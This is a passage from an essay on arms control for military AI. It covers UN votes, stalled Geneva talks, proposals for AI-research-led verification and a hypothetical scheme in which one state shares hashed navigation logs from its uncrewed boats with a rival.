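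In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the UN resolution on military AI, which named miscalculation among its concerns, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States joined them, along with Israel and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". This objection applies less to a hotline or a rule about boats, which two navies can agree on without a global body. Washington's deal with Beijing in September 2026 suggests that the United States distinguishes such bilateral agreements from global control.

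Talks on a binding agreement cover autonomous weapons but not headquarters software. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva ended without deciding whether negotiations on binding rules would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

### Whether AI researchers can help build verification

Fujimoto and Benz argue that diplomats can't solve the verification problem alone and that AI researchers should take a leading role. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors couldn't tell the two apart from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads. Both governments could accept its readings because any trained expert could check a physical measurement.

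No equivalent instrument exists for AI. Researchers can't yet examine a model and prove to a rival that it won't recommend a reckless attack. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a system states could open to inspection, such as its code, training data or logs, while keeping the rest private. They also propose monitoring how much computing power goes into military AI, if research confirms that this is a good measure of the danger.

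Computing power would probably be a poor guide to the risks of a shared layer, because the software that alerts Arden's missile crews may need very little. The software's danger comes from what it connects and how fast it does so, and Arden could change both with a small edit.

The main objection is that states won't expose systems that an enemy could then learn to defeat. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this and cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a discouraging precedent. It still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, because the same research serves civilian and military purposes, many private laboratories do it, and the skills have spread around the world. Software is even easier to copy, hide and change. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which may be true but doesn't give Arden a reason to show Belmar its code.

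Researchers could still help states prove narrower facts. For example, Arden could send Belmar a digital fingerprint of each entry in its uncrewed boats' logs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the entry and some random data, and Belmar couldn't work out the entry from it. After the incident at 09:35, Arden could reveal the few entries that record the navigation error. Belmar could then recalculate their fingerprints and confirm that nobody had rewritten them since that morning.

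This would not prove that the entries were true when the boat recorded them, and a state planning a deception could write false ones in advance. But Belmar could compare the entries with its own radar track of the boat. Arden would have to reveal only a few minutes of one boat's log, which its admirals are much more likely to accept than an inspection of the shared layer.
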